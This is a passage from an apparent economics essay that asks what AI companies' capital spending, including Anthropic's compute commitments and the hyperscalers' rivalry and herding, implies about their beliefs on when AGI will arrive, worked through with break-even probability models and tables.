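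Spare computing capacity is also more useful than an unsold newspaper. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. If demand is lower than expected, the company can use more of its capacity to train models. Amodei made the same point to Patel, but revenue from a better model next year would come too late to pay this year's bill.

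### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Nine months after the interview, Anthropic's orders no longer looked cautious. In November 2025 it had announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres, as Ma notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026). A draft of its prospectus listed commitments of at least $518 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (September 2026). By early November 2026 the total had reached $895.4 billion, excluding another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These figures cover different sets of contracts, so part of the rise comes from differences in what was counted.

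Anthropic's payments under the November total run until 2045, whereas the order that Amodei had ruled out was for $1 trillion a year. An amendment a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages a little over $100 billion a year through 2030, about a tenth of the annual amount he ruled out.

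By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought the rate to only about $42 billion by mid-August, so the company was well ahead of Amodei's faster case. But growth had slowed. Revenue rose by 46% between the second and third quarters, a pace that would multiply it by 4.6 over a full year, slightly below his slower case.

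Anthropic needs far less than tenfold revenue growth to meet its $452 billion of computing commitments. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would total about $290 billion by the end of 2030. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) counts $131 billion of money on hand, and the stock-market listing in November raised another $81 billion. Together these come to about $500 billion, which would cover the computing but not also four years of salaries and other costs, so Anthropic does need some growth.

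Anthropic's access to capital had also changed. Investors valued it at $965 billion in a spring funding round, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and at nearly $1.5 trillion when it listed. Its suppliers also lend to it or guarantee its debts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists up to $42 billion of financing from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that a separate company, which buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, has about $35 billion of debt, and that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

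The contracts reduce the cost of ordering too much capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it.

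Terms like these can change an order without any change in the forecast. The buyer whose loss on an unused dollar of computing is four times her profit on a used one orders $250 billion, the 20th percentile of her demand forecast. If a right to cancel halves that loss, she orders at the 33rd percentile instead. With a 70% chance of tenfold growth, that raises her order to $1 trillion.

Anthropic can still lose heavily if demand falls, because many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little notice, while it has less freedom to cut its computing spending. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales in June, equal to about 15% of its computing bill for the 12 months from October.

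It is harder to say whether Amodei's beliefs changed. The draft prospectus said that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Patience cites a survey that supports this, in which 62% of companies using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had recently had work slowed or blocked by usage limits, against 37% for ChatGPT. But a company that is short of computing today has reason to get more, whatever anyone thinks about AGI. On the day of the listing, Amodei repeated what he had told Patel, that it was difficult to predict how much computing Anthropic needed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

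Higher revenue, easier finance and more flexible contracts are enough to explain the larger orders, so the orders don't show whether Amodei became more confident about AGI. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, a little over $100 billion of computing a year would support about $220 billion of revenue, less than the $250 billion that Amodei's slower case reached by the end of 2027. Anthropic can add to its orders later, but those it has already placed would also suit a company that expected to wait ten years for trillions of dollars in revenue.

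## Rivals, imitation and the fear of falling behind

The hyperscalers could be raising their capex plans because they are copying one another, because their managers are protecting themselves from blame, or because each company needs to build when its rivals build. Each explanation changes what the spending implies about belief in AGI, so counting the plans as several separate judgments that AI will pay could be a mistake.

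### Learning from other people's choices

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible people can ignore what they know. Banerjee imagined 100 diners choosing between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours the first, but 99 diners have private information that the second is better. The remaining diner chooses before the others and picks the first. The next diner decides that this choice cancels out her own information, so she follows general opinion and picks the first too. Everyone after her does the same, so all 100 diners eat at the worse restaurant.

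Suppose five companies, A to E, decide in turn whether to build for AGI. Each starts with even odds on AGI and has a private study that is right 70% of the time. Building is worthwhile if AGI is more likely than not. A favourable study multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one divides them by the same number.

If all five build based only on their own studies, an observer can multiply the odds by 7/3 for each of them. The result is (7/3)^5, or odds of about 69 to 1, which is a 98.6% chance of AGI.

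Now suppose each company can see the earlier choices. A builds only if its study is favourable, so its choice reveals the result. If B's study were unfavourable, the odds would be even again. We assume B would follow its study in that case, so its decision to build also reveals a favourable result. The odds are now (7/3)², a probability of 84.5%. C should build even if its study is unfavourable, because the odds would still be 7/3, or 70%. C's choice therefore reveals nothing about its study, and the same is true of D and E. Economists call this an information cascade. The observer's estimate should stay at 84.5%, however many more companies build.

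The break-even probability in this illustration is 50%. In the data-centre example it is only 11.8%, and that makes the problem worse:

| Starting belief | Break-even probability | Belief justified by five independent favourable studies | Belief justified by five purchases in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98.6% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 88.5% | 37.7% |
| 50% | 11.8% | 98.6% | 50% |

In the last row, an unfavourable study would still leave A with a belief of 30%, well above 11.8%. A therefore builds regardless of what its study shows, as do the others, so the observer learns nothing from any of them. When success would pay far more than failure would cost, companies have less reason to act on their own doubts.

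Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that cascades are fragile. In the first row, a single unfavourable public study of the same quality would lower the odds to 7/3. The next company whose own study was also unfavourable would face even odds and might stop. Capex could therefore fall sharply after fairly modest news.

Hyperscalers fit this model imperfectly. They choose how much to build as well as whether to build, and the amount can reveal private information that a yes or no would hide. They also revise their plans every quarter, after seeing how earlier purchases have done. Both make a complete cascade less likely. But the companies' studies are not independent, because the companies read the same research and buy many of the same chips. If all five relied on one shared study, their purchases would justify only 70% confidence, even if none of them copied another.

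### Managers who would rather be wrong together

In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein gave a different reason for copying. In their model, able managers receive useful information, other managers receive noise, and nobody knows who is which. Able managers tend to act alike because their information reflects the same truth. A manager who acts differently therefore looks less able, while one who makes the same mistake as everybody else can blame bad luck.

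Suppose a manager in the data-centre example dislikes being alone in a mistake as much as she dislikes a loss of 100 to the company. If her rivals are all building, she risks that embarrassment only by abstaining, when AGI then arrives. She builds if

300p − 40(1 − p) ≥ −100p

which requires p to be at least 9.1%. If none of her rivals is building, she risks embarrassment only by building, when AGI then fails to arrive. Her loss in that case is 140 instead of 40, and she needs a probability of at least 31.8%.

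A manager who gives AGI a 10% chance would therefore build when other companies are building, even though shareholders need a probability of at least 11.8% to break even. This differs from a cascade, in which every company makes the best use of what it has seen. The model probably applies better to hired executives than to Mark Zuckerberg, whose voting control of Meta makes him hard to fire.

### How rivals change the break-even probability

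A company may also have a good commercial reason to respond to its rivals. If a rival builds and AGI arrives, a company that abstained may lose customers it already had. If AGI does not arrive, it may still lose some of them to a rival with better AI products. Call these losses c and d. Buying the data centre is then worthwhile if

p × (300 + c) ≥ (1 − p) × (40 − d)

| Loss from abstaining if AGI arrives (c) | Loss from abstaining if it does not (d) | Break-even probability |
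|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.8% |
| 400 | 0 | 5.4% |
| 0 | 20 | 6.3% |
| 400 | 20 | 2.8% |
| 0 | 40 | 0% |

In the last row, building the data centre loses 40 without AGI, and so does abstaining. Since the company loses no more by building, we cannot infer from the purchase whether it believes in AGI. This may describe a cloud company whose customers would move all their computing elsewhere if it could not supply AI.

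If d were slightly more than 40, two companies that were both certain AGI would not arrive could each build because the other was building. Each would lose 40. Both would be better off if neither built, but either one would do worse by stopping alone.

The loss of 400 also depends on whether the rival builds. If the company thinks the rival will build with probability b, the expected loss is 400b and the break-even probability of AGI is 40 ÷ (340 + 400b). A company that gives AGI an 8% chance should build if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to build, and otherwise abstain. Its purchase therefore reflects its expectations about its rival as well as about AI.

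Rivals can also discourage investment. If two data centres had to share the AGI market and each returned 200 instead of 400, with no loss from abstaining, the break-even probability would rise to 40/140, or 28.6%. An analyst who ignored this would understate the companies' confidence. A rival's data centre can therefore make another one more or less attractive, and total capex does not show which effect is larger.

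### What executives say about underinvesting

Executives who approve AI spending have often described the threat of falling behind. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, whether hyperscalers might soon have too much capacity. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that spare infrastructure would last a long time and that Alphabet could use it across its other businesses.

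Pichai's answer combines a large loss from abstaining with a small loss from building too much. If other uses raised the data centre's return without AGI from 60 to 80, the break-even probability would fall from 11.8% to 6.3%. Adding a loss of 400 from abstaining would lower it further, to 2.8%. His argument can therefore justify heavy spending by someone who thinks AGI is unlikely.

Zuckerberg was more explicit about AGI-like technology in September 2025. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, reports that he called wasting that much very unfortunate but thought "the risk is higher on the other side". He feared that superintelligence would be possible in three years when Meta had built for five, but he did not say how likely that scenario was. If arriving late would cost Meta $1 trillion, risking $200 billion to avoid that loss would make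 sense if the scenario's probability were above about 17%. For a $4 trillion loss, the threshold would be about 5%. His comparison resembles minimax regret, a decision rule that does not use probabilities.

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, made a related argument about timing in October 2026: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). That is a reason to build early with or without AGI. Shontell (2026) reports in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* that Porat confirmed Alphabet would spend "significantly more" in 2027, and judges that not investing is arguably the bigger risk for the company.

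The warning in that article came from Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies, who thinks cheap Chinese models will destroy much of the capital America is investing in AI. In response, Porat cited strong demand and a shortage of capacity. If Wood is right, the fear of falling behind is a weaker reason to spend, because the companies that build first may gain little.

Other statements from 2026 rely less on fear. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) reported that Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 82%. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Andy Jassy as saying in April that he firmly expected attractive returns, at least for Amazon. These executives can now point to sales, so rivalry and a belief in AGI are less necessary to explain what they buy.

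In September 2026, according to Kiplinger, Sam Altman said OpenAI would use all its planned computing profitably, but that he worried about the world's plans as a whole. If most executives think their own company is the exception, each can invest confidently while expecting the industry to build too much.

Hyperscalers' customers also fear falling behind. A survey by the network-equipment company Cisco found that most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI (Dunham, 2026, *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing*). Customers who buy AI because they fear missing out give hyperscalers real revenue, at least for a while.

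### Companies that held back

Apple shows that a rich technology company can decline to match its rivals' spending. It spent about $13 billion on capital equipment in its 2025 financial year, while Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in calendar 2025. Apple could easily have afforded more, so its lower spending is better evidence of a choice than a poorer company's would be.

Apple's relatively low spending on data centres is poor evidence that it doubts AGI. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support Apple's own, so Apple can obtain advanced AI without building all the computing behind it. Suppose a company would gain 300 from building its own data centre if AGI arrived and lose 40 if it didn't, while buying from a supplier would gain it 250 with AGI and cost nothing without it. Building would then add only 50 with AGI and still lose 40 without it, so it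 would be the better choice only if the probability of AGI were above 40/90, or 44.4%. A company that gave AGI a 40% chance could sensibly buy from a supplier instead.

Apple also has no large cloud business to defend. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet sell computing to other companies, and a customer that cannot get AI capacity from one of them may move its ordinary computing elsewhere too. The difference between Apple's spending and theirs could therefore come from what each company sells, even if all four had the same forecast.

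Anthropic held back in early 2026 because Dario Amodei feared bankruptcy, Ma reported, even though Amodei felt the same pressure as his rivals. Kiplinger quotes him acknowledging two months earlier that competition pushes every AI company to go further.

### The reflection problem

Companies' spending may rise together because they respond to one another's spending, to other characteristics of their rivals, or to outside news that reaches them all. Charles Manski showed in 1993 that this is why copying can't be measured by checking whether companies spend more when their rivals do. He called the difficulty the reflection problem, because someone watching a person and their mirror image move at the same time cannot tell from the movements alone which causes the other.

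A short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that each company's spending is

spending = direct response to news + k × average spending in the group

where k measures copying. If the companies are alike, each one's spending equals the average, so

average spending = direct response ÷ (1 − k)

If encouraging news about AI raises each company's capex by $20 billion, each might have responded directly by the full $20 billion without copying, by $10 billion with k at 1/2, or by $5 billion with k at 3/4. Capex is identical in all three cases, but the direct response is four times as large in the first as in the last. Wachter and Wachter's separate productivity factors for each hyperscaler have the same weakness, because each factor includes whatever that company spent in response to the others.

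Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Laurent Frésard got around this problem in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (2021) by studying companies whose markets only partly overlap. Suppose A competes with B, and B competes with C, but A and C share no market. News about C's market can then change B's investment without directly concerning A. If A's investment changes too, A is probably responding to B. They found that companies invested more when their competitors did, and that the effect was stronger in concentrated markets and among smaller companies with less precise information.

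In an earlier study, Thierry Foucault and Frésard found that companies invested 5.9% more when their competitors' share valuations were one standard deviation higher. Both results fit the idea that managers learn from their peers. This effect may be strong among the hyperscalers because their market is concentrated, or weak because they are large and well informed.

### Recovering a company's beliefs about its rivals

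Economists who study competition have a more direct way to separate a company's beliefs about its rivals from its own costs and revenues. They usually simplify the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that each company's beliefs match how its rivals actually behave. *Firms' Beliefs and Learning* (Aguirregabiria and Jeon, 2018) explains that this assumption supplies the beliefs, and that the separation is harder without it. The assumption is also least plausible in new markets, such as AI computing. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) cites evidence of biased beliefs in American telephone markets after deregulation and in the early years of British fast food.

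Aguirregabiria asks what an economist can learn without that assumption. Consider two companies that each decide whether to build in many local markets. A's expected gain from building, compared with not building, is

expected gain = g₀ + b × (g₁ − g₀)

Here b is A's belief that B will build, g₀ is A's gain if B does not build, and g₁ is A's gain if B does. The economist can estimate the left side from how often A builds, given an assumption about the costs that only A can see, but this gives only one equation for the three unknowns b, g₀ and g₁.

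The solution is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable directly affects one company's profit but affects the other's only through what the companies do. Suppose B's electricity price is such a variable. If A builds less often in markets where B pays more for electricity, A must think that B is less likely to build there, because B's electricity price doesn't directly affect A's own costs or revenues.

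Say that A's expected gain is 8 where B's electricity is cheap, 6 where its price is moderate and 3 where it is expensive. All three gains contain the same unknown g₀ and g₁, which cancel when the economist takes the ratio of two differences:

(b cheap − b moderate) ÷ (b cheap − b expensive) = (8 − 6) ÷ (8 − 3) = 40%

The economist still does not know any of A's three beliefs, but she knows that the fall from cheap to moderate markets is 40% of the fall from cheap to expensive ones. She can compare this ratio with B's behaviour. If B builds in 80% of cheap markets, 60% of moderate ones and 30% of expensive ones, its ratio is also 40%, and A's beliefs pass the test. If B instead builds in only 40% of moderate markets, its ratio is 80%, and A has misjudged its rival.

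More data give more precise answers. If the economist knows that B's decision to build raises A's gain by 10, A's belief must fall by 20 percentage points from the cheap case to the moderate one, and by 50 from the cheap case to the expensive one. If she knows all of A's costs and revenues, she can calculate the beliefs themselves.

The method needs a stronger assumption when applied to investment, because companies also care about later years. If B has an expensive electricity contract today, its electricity will probably be expensive next year too, so A may respond to B's expected future behaviour as well as its present behaviour. Aguirregabiria therefore requires that the variable's next value not depend on its present one, once the economist knows what B does now. Electricity prices usually don't meet this condition. The capacity a company starts the year with can meet it, if the company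 then chooses a new level that replaces the old one. Even when the condition is met, the method recovers only A's belief about what B is doing now.

Knowing how likely A thinks its rival is to build does not reveal A's belief about AGI, but it could remove one obstacle to inferring that belief. In the data-centre example with a loss of 400 from abstaining, A's break-even probability could be anywhere from 5.4% to 11.8%. An analyst who learned that A gives its rival a 50% chance of building would know that it was 7.4%.

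### What container companies believed about demand

In *Learning and Investment under Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping*, Jeon (2017) examined beliefs closer to those that matter for AI. She asked why shipping companies ordered so many vessels before the 2008 financial crisis. A new ship takes two to four years to arrive, so many of those vessels entered service after trade had collapsed. Average freight prices from Asia to Europe fell by more than half between 2007 and 2009.

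The data cover 17 companies in every quarter from 2006 to 2014, or 612 observations. These companies ran more than 95% of shipping capacity between Asia and Europe. Most studies of investment assume what companies believe and infer their costs from what they buy. Jeon instead inferred the demand companies expected from the ships they ordered. This was possible because the prices of new ships and of scrap were on record, and Jeon could estimate profits from freight prices and quantities.

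In the model, demand each quarter depends partly on demand in the previous quarter, but companies do not know how strongly. They re-estimate the relationship as new figures arrive and may give recent quarters more weight. Jeon simulated the industry 1,000 times under each set of assumptions and compared the results with actual orders and fleets. The closest match came from assuming that companies gave a ten-year-old observation 45% as much weight as the latest one, so a few good years made them considerably more optimistic.

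Jeon then compared these companies with hypothetical ones that knew the true demand process, though not its future ups and downs. The better-informed companies invested 17% less in total and held back during the boom. As a separate check, Jeon compared the estimated beliefs with professional forecasts of European growth. The two matched well on how uncertain the future was (a correlation of 0.85) but only weakly on expected growth (0.21).

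Rivalry had a larger effect on investment than imperfect knowledge. If one owner had made every company's decisions, investment would have been 34% lower, and a merger of the two largest companies would have reduced it by 7.5%. Part of the 34% comes from a monopolist's wish to keep freight prices high. The rest arises because competing companies took business from one another and ordered early, before rivals' orders raised the price of ships. Learning strengthened these motives, since companies became more optimistic just when they most wanted to order ahead of their rivals. The published version, *Learning and investment under demand uncertainty in container shipping* (Jeon, 2022), also finds that uncertainty about demand intensifies rivalry.

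The study had to assume that all the companies shared the same beliefs about demand and judged their rivals correctly. Aguirregabiria's method does not assume that companies share the same beliefs about rivals or judge them correctly, but it does not cover beliefs about demand. Other researchers interpret the shipping boom differently. *Optimal competitive capacity strategies* (2023) models two companies that respond to each other's present and future capacity. It concludes that the real investments fitted an optimal strategy, despite the losses and bankruptcies that followed, so an industry can build far too much even if none of its companies makes a mistake.

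### A suitable variable among AI companies

Jeon's approach needs market prices for the asset, and AI has them for chips, electricity and rented computing. But Jeon considered it essential to observe both a boom and a bust. Demand for AI computing has only grown since 2022, so a company that extrapolates recent sales and one that expects AGI would both have kept buying. Nor can anyone use past earnings to estimate what a data centre would earn after AGI. The method might show how much demand hyperscalers expect over the next few years, which is useful, but it would not show what they believe about AGI.

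Aguirregabiria's approach needs something that changes one company's reasons to build and leaves its rivals' profits alone. Several events look promising at first:

| Event or difference | Company affected | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed grid connection | Owner of the site | Rivals may get the chips that the owner cannot use |
| Large fine or legal charge | Alphabet or Meta in 2026 | Neither cut its capex plan, so rivals had little to react to |
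| Cheaper chips of its own design | Alphabet | Alphabet also sells them to other AI companies |
| More data centres from before the boom | Amazon | They still compete for rivals' customers |

The delayed connection is probably the best of these, especially if the site is too small to affect the market for chips. An analyst could check whether rivals changed their plans nearby after an unexpected delay. But the delay would have to be short, or rivals would be responding to its effect on later years. A short delay at a small site is unlikely to alter plans worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

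The sample is also small. Five hyperscalers over the four years since late 2022 provide about 80 quarterly observations, compared with Jeon's 612. Data on individual sites would add observations and might show whether Microsoft builds in Virginia because it expects Amazon to build there. Such data would show much less about whether either company builds because it fears the other will reach AGI first, since that is a single contest and not a local one.

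## From expected revenue to an AGI date

Even an analyst who knew a company's exact break-even probability couldn't derive an AGI date directly from it, for two reasons. First, the company needs large revenue, which might come from AI that falls short of AGI. Second, it needs that revenue while the hardware still works, so what happens afterwards has little bearing on its decision to buy.

### Large revenue with and without AGI

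In the data-centre example, only AGI could bring the return of 400. Now suppose that large revenue from any source brings 400, and that the data centre otherwise returns 60. The 11.8% threshold then applies to large revenue. Write p for the company's belief that AGI will arrive in time, a for the chance of large revenue if it does, and b for the chance if it does not:

probability of large revenue = p × a + (1 − p) × b

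Solving for p gives

p = (probability of large revenue − b) ÷ (a − b)

AGI would not guarantee large revenue, because free models might compete the profits away, so the table sets a at 70%.

| Chance that ordinary AI brings large revenue (b) | Lowest AGI probability that justifies the purchase |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% |
| 5% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 11.8% or more | 0% |

Small errors have a large effect on the inferred AGI probability when b is close to the threshold. With b at 10%, an analyst who put the threshold at 13% instead of 11.8% would infer a probability of 5% instead of 2.9%.

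David Cahn argues for the first row in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), where he says technology companies now have to deliver AGI. But in *AI in 2026* he predicted delays for both data centres and AGI while customers adopted AI faster. That forecast fits a row further down the table, because faster adoption is how ordinary AI would become profitable. The LessWrong post *The biggest bet in history* describes how hyperscalers could also get paid without AGI if governments banned free models and so protected the leading ones from competition. A company that gave such a ban a 12% chance and expected large revenue from it could justify the data centre without believing in AGI.

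Recent sales make a value of zero hard to defend. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026). The two companies' combined third-quarter sales were $108 billion at an annual rate. That sum mixes two measures, because Anthropic counts sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

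The $108 billion is about 8% of the $1.4 trillion a year that customers would have to spend to meet the LessWrong post's requirement. Sales would have to slightly more than double every year to reach that level by the end of 2029, the post's deadline. Both companies grew faster than that over the past year, and other vendors' sales also count towards the total. But growth usually slows as companies get bigger, and Anthropic's already has. OpenAI also lost $10.9 billion from operations in the quarter, so its investors are still paying part of its computing bill. Still, a hyperscaler needs to believe only that ordinary AI has about a one-in-eight chance of earning enough, which seems reasonable for its finance department to believe.

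Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects something like this. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his five-year forecast of "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard", without a singularity. He also thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the industry with modest profits, so we cannot tell from his forecast how high b is.

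The split also depends on where one draws the line between AGI and ordinary AI. Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved AGI. Halperin replied that no model has achieved it by a standard based on what a well-educated adult can do. If Huang is right, p is already 100% and current revenue is revenue from AGI. Even by a stricter definition, AI good enough to earn $1.4 trillion a year might be close to the line, so a company could expect that revenue without having decided whether it will come from AGI.

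### From a probability to a date

Suppose now that the analyst has settled on a probability that AGI will arrive while the hardware is in use. Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate corresponds to a life of about four years for servers and chips. If the probability for those four years is 11.8%, the chance of no AGI is 88.2%. With the same chance of arrival each year, the yearly chance of no AGI is the fourth root of 88.2%, or 96.9%, which leaves a 3.1% chance that it arrives. It then takes about 22 years for the chance of no AGI to fall to one half:

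0.969^22 ≈ 0.5

That is the median wait. The table repeats the calculation for the AGI probabilities above and for two more: the 51.6% that applies to owners whose consumption would double because of AGI, and the 1.6% that applies to owners whose consumption would halve.

| Probability of AGI within four years | Yearly chance | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6% | 16.6% | About 4 years |
| 16.8% | 4.5% | 15 years |
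| 11.8% | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2.9% | 0.7% | 93 years |
| 1.6% | 0.4% | About 170 years |

Since a break-even probability is a minimum, each median is the longest wait that fits the purchase.

The constant yearly chance does most of the work here, and nothing in the purchase supports it. Keep the four-year probability at 11.8% and change only what the company expects after that:

| Yearly chance of AGI after the fourth year | Median wait |
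|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 6.5 years |
| 3.1% | 22 years |
| 1% | About 60 years |
| 0% | Never |

All five companies would make the same decision about the data centre. The last one might think that present methods will reach AGI either within four years or never.

The yearly chance of AGI could fall or rise over time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power will slow because larger projects take longer to plan and build. If AGI depends on that growth, the yearly chance may fall. Sudden gains in AI would raise it, and Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of such gains.

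Epoch AI also describes companies scaling up in stages, for example tenfold at a time, and deciding after each stage whether to continue. A stage can be worth paying for partly because the company will learn from it whether the next one is worthwhile. The 11.8% threshold leaves out the value of that information, so a company that invests for this reason may believe the probability is lower than 11.8%.

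### Construction time and the wait for revenue

A data centre earns nothing until it opens, and AGI might earn nothing for some time after it arrives. The last useful date for AGI, counted from the order, is

deadline = construction time + life of the hardware − time from AGI to revenue

Construction time moves the deadline later. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Getting electricity can take longer. According to Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026), building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the average wait for power is four years.

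The longer revenue takes to follow AGI, the earlier the deadline for AGI. Amodei thought this delay could be anywhere from one to five years. The table applies these delays to hardware that lasts four years, assuming an 11.8% probability of AGI by the deadline and a constant chance of AGI each year.

| Construction | Time from AGI to revenue | Deadline for AGI | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 years | 22 years |
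| 2 years | None | 6 years | 33 years |
| 4 years | None | 8 years | 44 years |
| None | 2 years | 2 years | 11 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 22 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 5.5 years |

So the same purchase and probability give a median from under six years to 44 years, depending on two delays that the analyst has to estimate separately. Epoch AI expects that at the start of 2028 Meta's Hyperion will become the largest data centre it tracks. Chips that begin work there in January 2028 would last until about January 2032. If revenue comes two years after AGI, AGI would have to arrive by January 2030 for those chips to earn any of it.

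The construction time to use depends on what the company is buying. Companies usually order chips well after they commit to the building. Anthropic secures computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Microsoft told investors in July that in its largest regions it had nearly halved the time between a chip's delivery and its first use over the past year, which makes the deadline for those chips slightly earlier.

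Using a single deadline also overstates the revenue from AGI that arrives late. If AGI arrives a month before the chips wear out, the company gets one month of high revenue, not the full revenue of 400. Suppose the data centre earns its money evenly over four years and AGI raises its earnings only from the day it arrives. To break even, the company must expect AGI to be present for an average of 11.8% of the hardware's life. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year, it must be about 6.2% a year, or 22.6% over four years. The longest median wait for AGI at which the company still breaks even then falls from 22 years to 11.

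### What chips, buildings and power contracts can show

Chip purchases should be the best evidence about near dates, because only AGI that arrives soon can cover their cost. Longer contracts could still pay off if AGI comes much later. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's leases on equipment from Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20. 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026) reports that Oracle has $260 billion of leases that have not yet started and will last 15 to 19 years. Microsoft now assumes that its own buildings last 25 years.

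| Asset or contract | Length | Longest median wait if the purchase needs an 11.8% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | 4 years | 22 years |
| Anthropic's chip leases | 5 years | 28 years |
| Oracle's data-centre leases | 15–19 years | 83–105 years |
| Anthropic's longest power and site contracts | 20 years | 111 years |
| Microsoft's buildings | 25 years | 138 years |

These figures ignore both delays and assume a constant yearly chance. They probably also overstate what the long contracts imply, since a building or a power supply can serve several generations of chips and can also support ordinary computing. A long lease may therefore be worth signing even with no chance of AGI.

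Some of the hyperscalers' leases start years from now, as late as 2036 for Meta and the 2034 financial year for Microsoft (Sean 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*). Like the length of the leases, these start dates fit almost any forecast of AGI. Some of the commitments may also never take effect. btw.media notes that part of Microsoft's $329.1 billion of future leases, the total in its last annual filing, depends on conditions that the parties have not yet met.

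Customers commit for much shorter periods. In October 2025 Microsoft said its signed commercial orders lasted two years on average. Oracle has warned that its leases may not match its customers' contracts. The companies are therefore betting that demand will outlast their current orders, but they may expect that demand to come from ordinary cloud customers.

The mix of assets a company buys is weak evidence of when it expects AGI. A company that expected AGI in two years would want chips now, while one that expected it in 15 might secure land and power and wait, but companies can make the same choices for other reasons. Anthropic's stated strategy is to secure data-centre space early and put off larger purchases of chips. That makes sense whenever AGI is due, because buildings take longer to prepare than chips and newer chips are better. The opposite approach, spending heavily on chips, can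 also be cautious. In July Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said most of the company's capex went on short-lived chips and that it could slow down if demand weakened, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Accounting also affects the mix of chips and buildings in capex. This summer Microsoft raised the assumed life of its buildings from 15 years to 25. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that, according to Hood, the change would move many future leases into a category that Microsoft leaves out of capex. An analyst who compared Microsoft's capex before and after the change would see a shift towards chips that was unrelated to when Microsoft expects AGI.

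Rental prices may be more useful than quantities. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that a megawatt of AI computing rents for about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months, but for only $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year on five-year contracts. If the short-term price held for the first year, the dearest five-year contract would imply an average of

(5 × 18.7 − 40) ÷ 4 = $13.4 million

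for each of the other four years, a third of today's short-term price. Owners who expected AGI to make computing far more valuable within five years would have a reason to refuse such terms. Their acceptance is some evidence that they do not expect this, but it is weak. Old chips lose value as new ones appear, the contracts cover different hardware, and an owner who needs a loan may have to accept a low price to get a long contract.

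### Assumptions behind a quoted date

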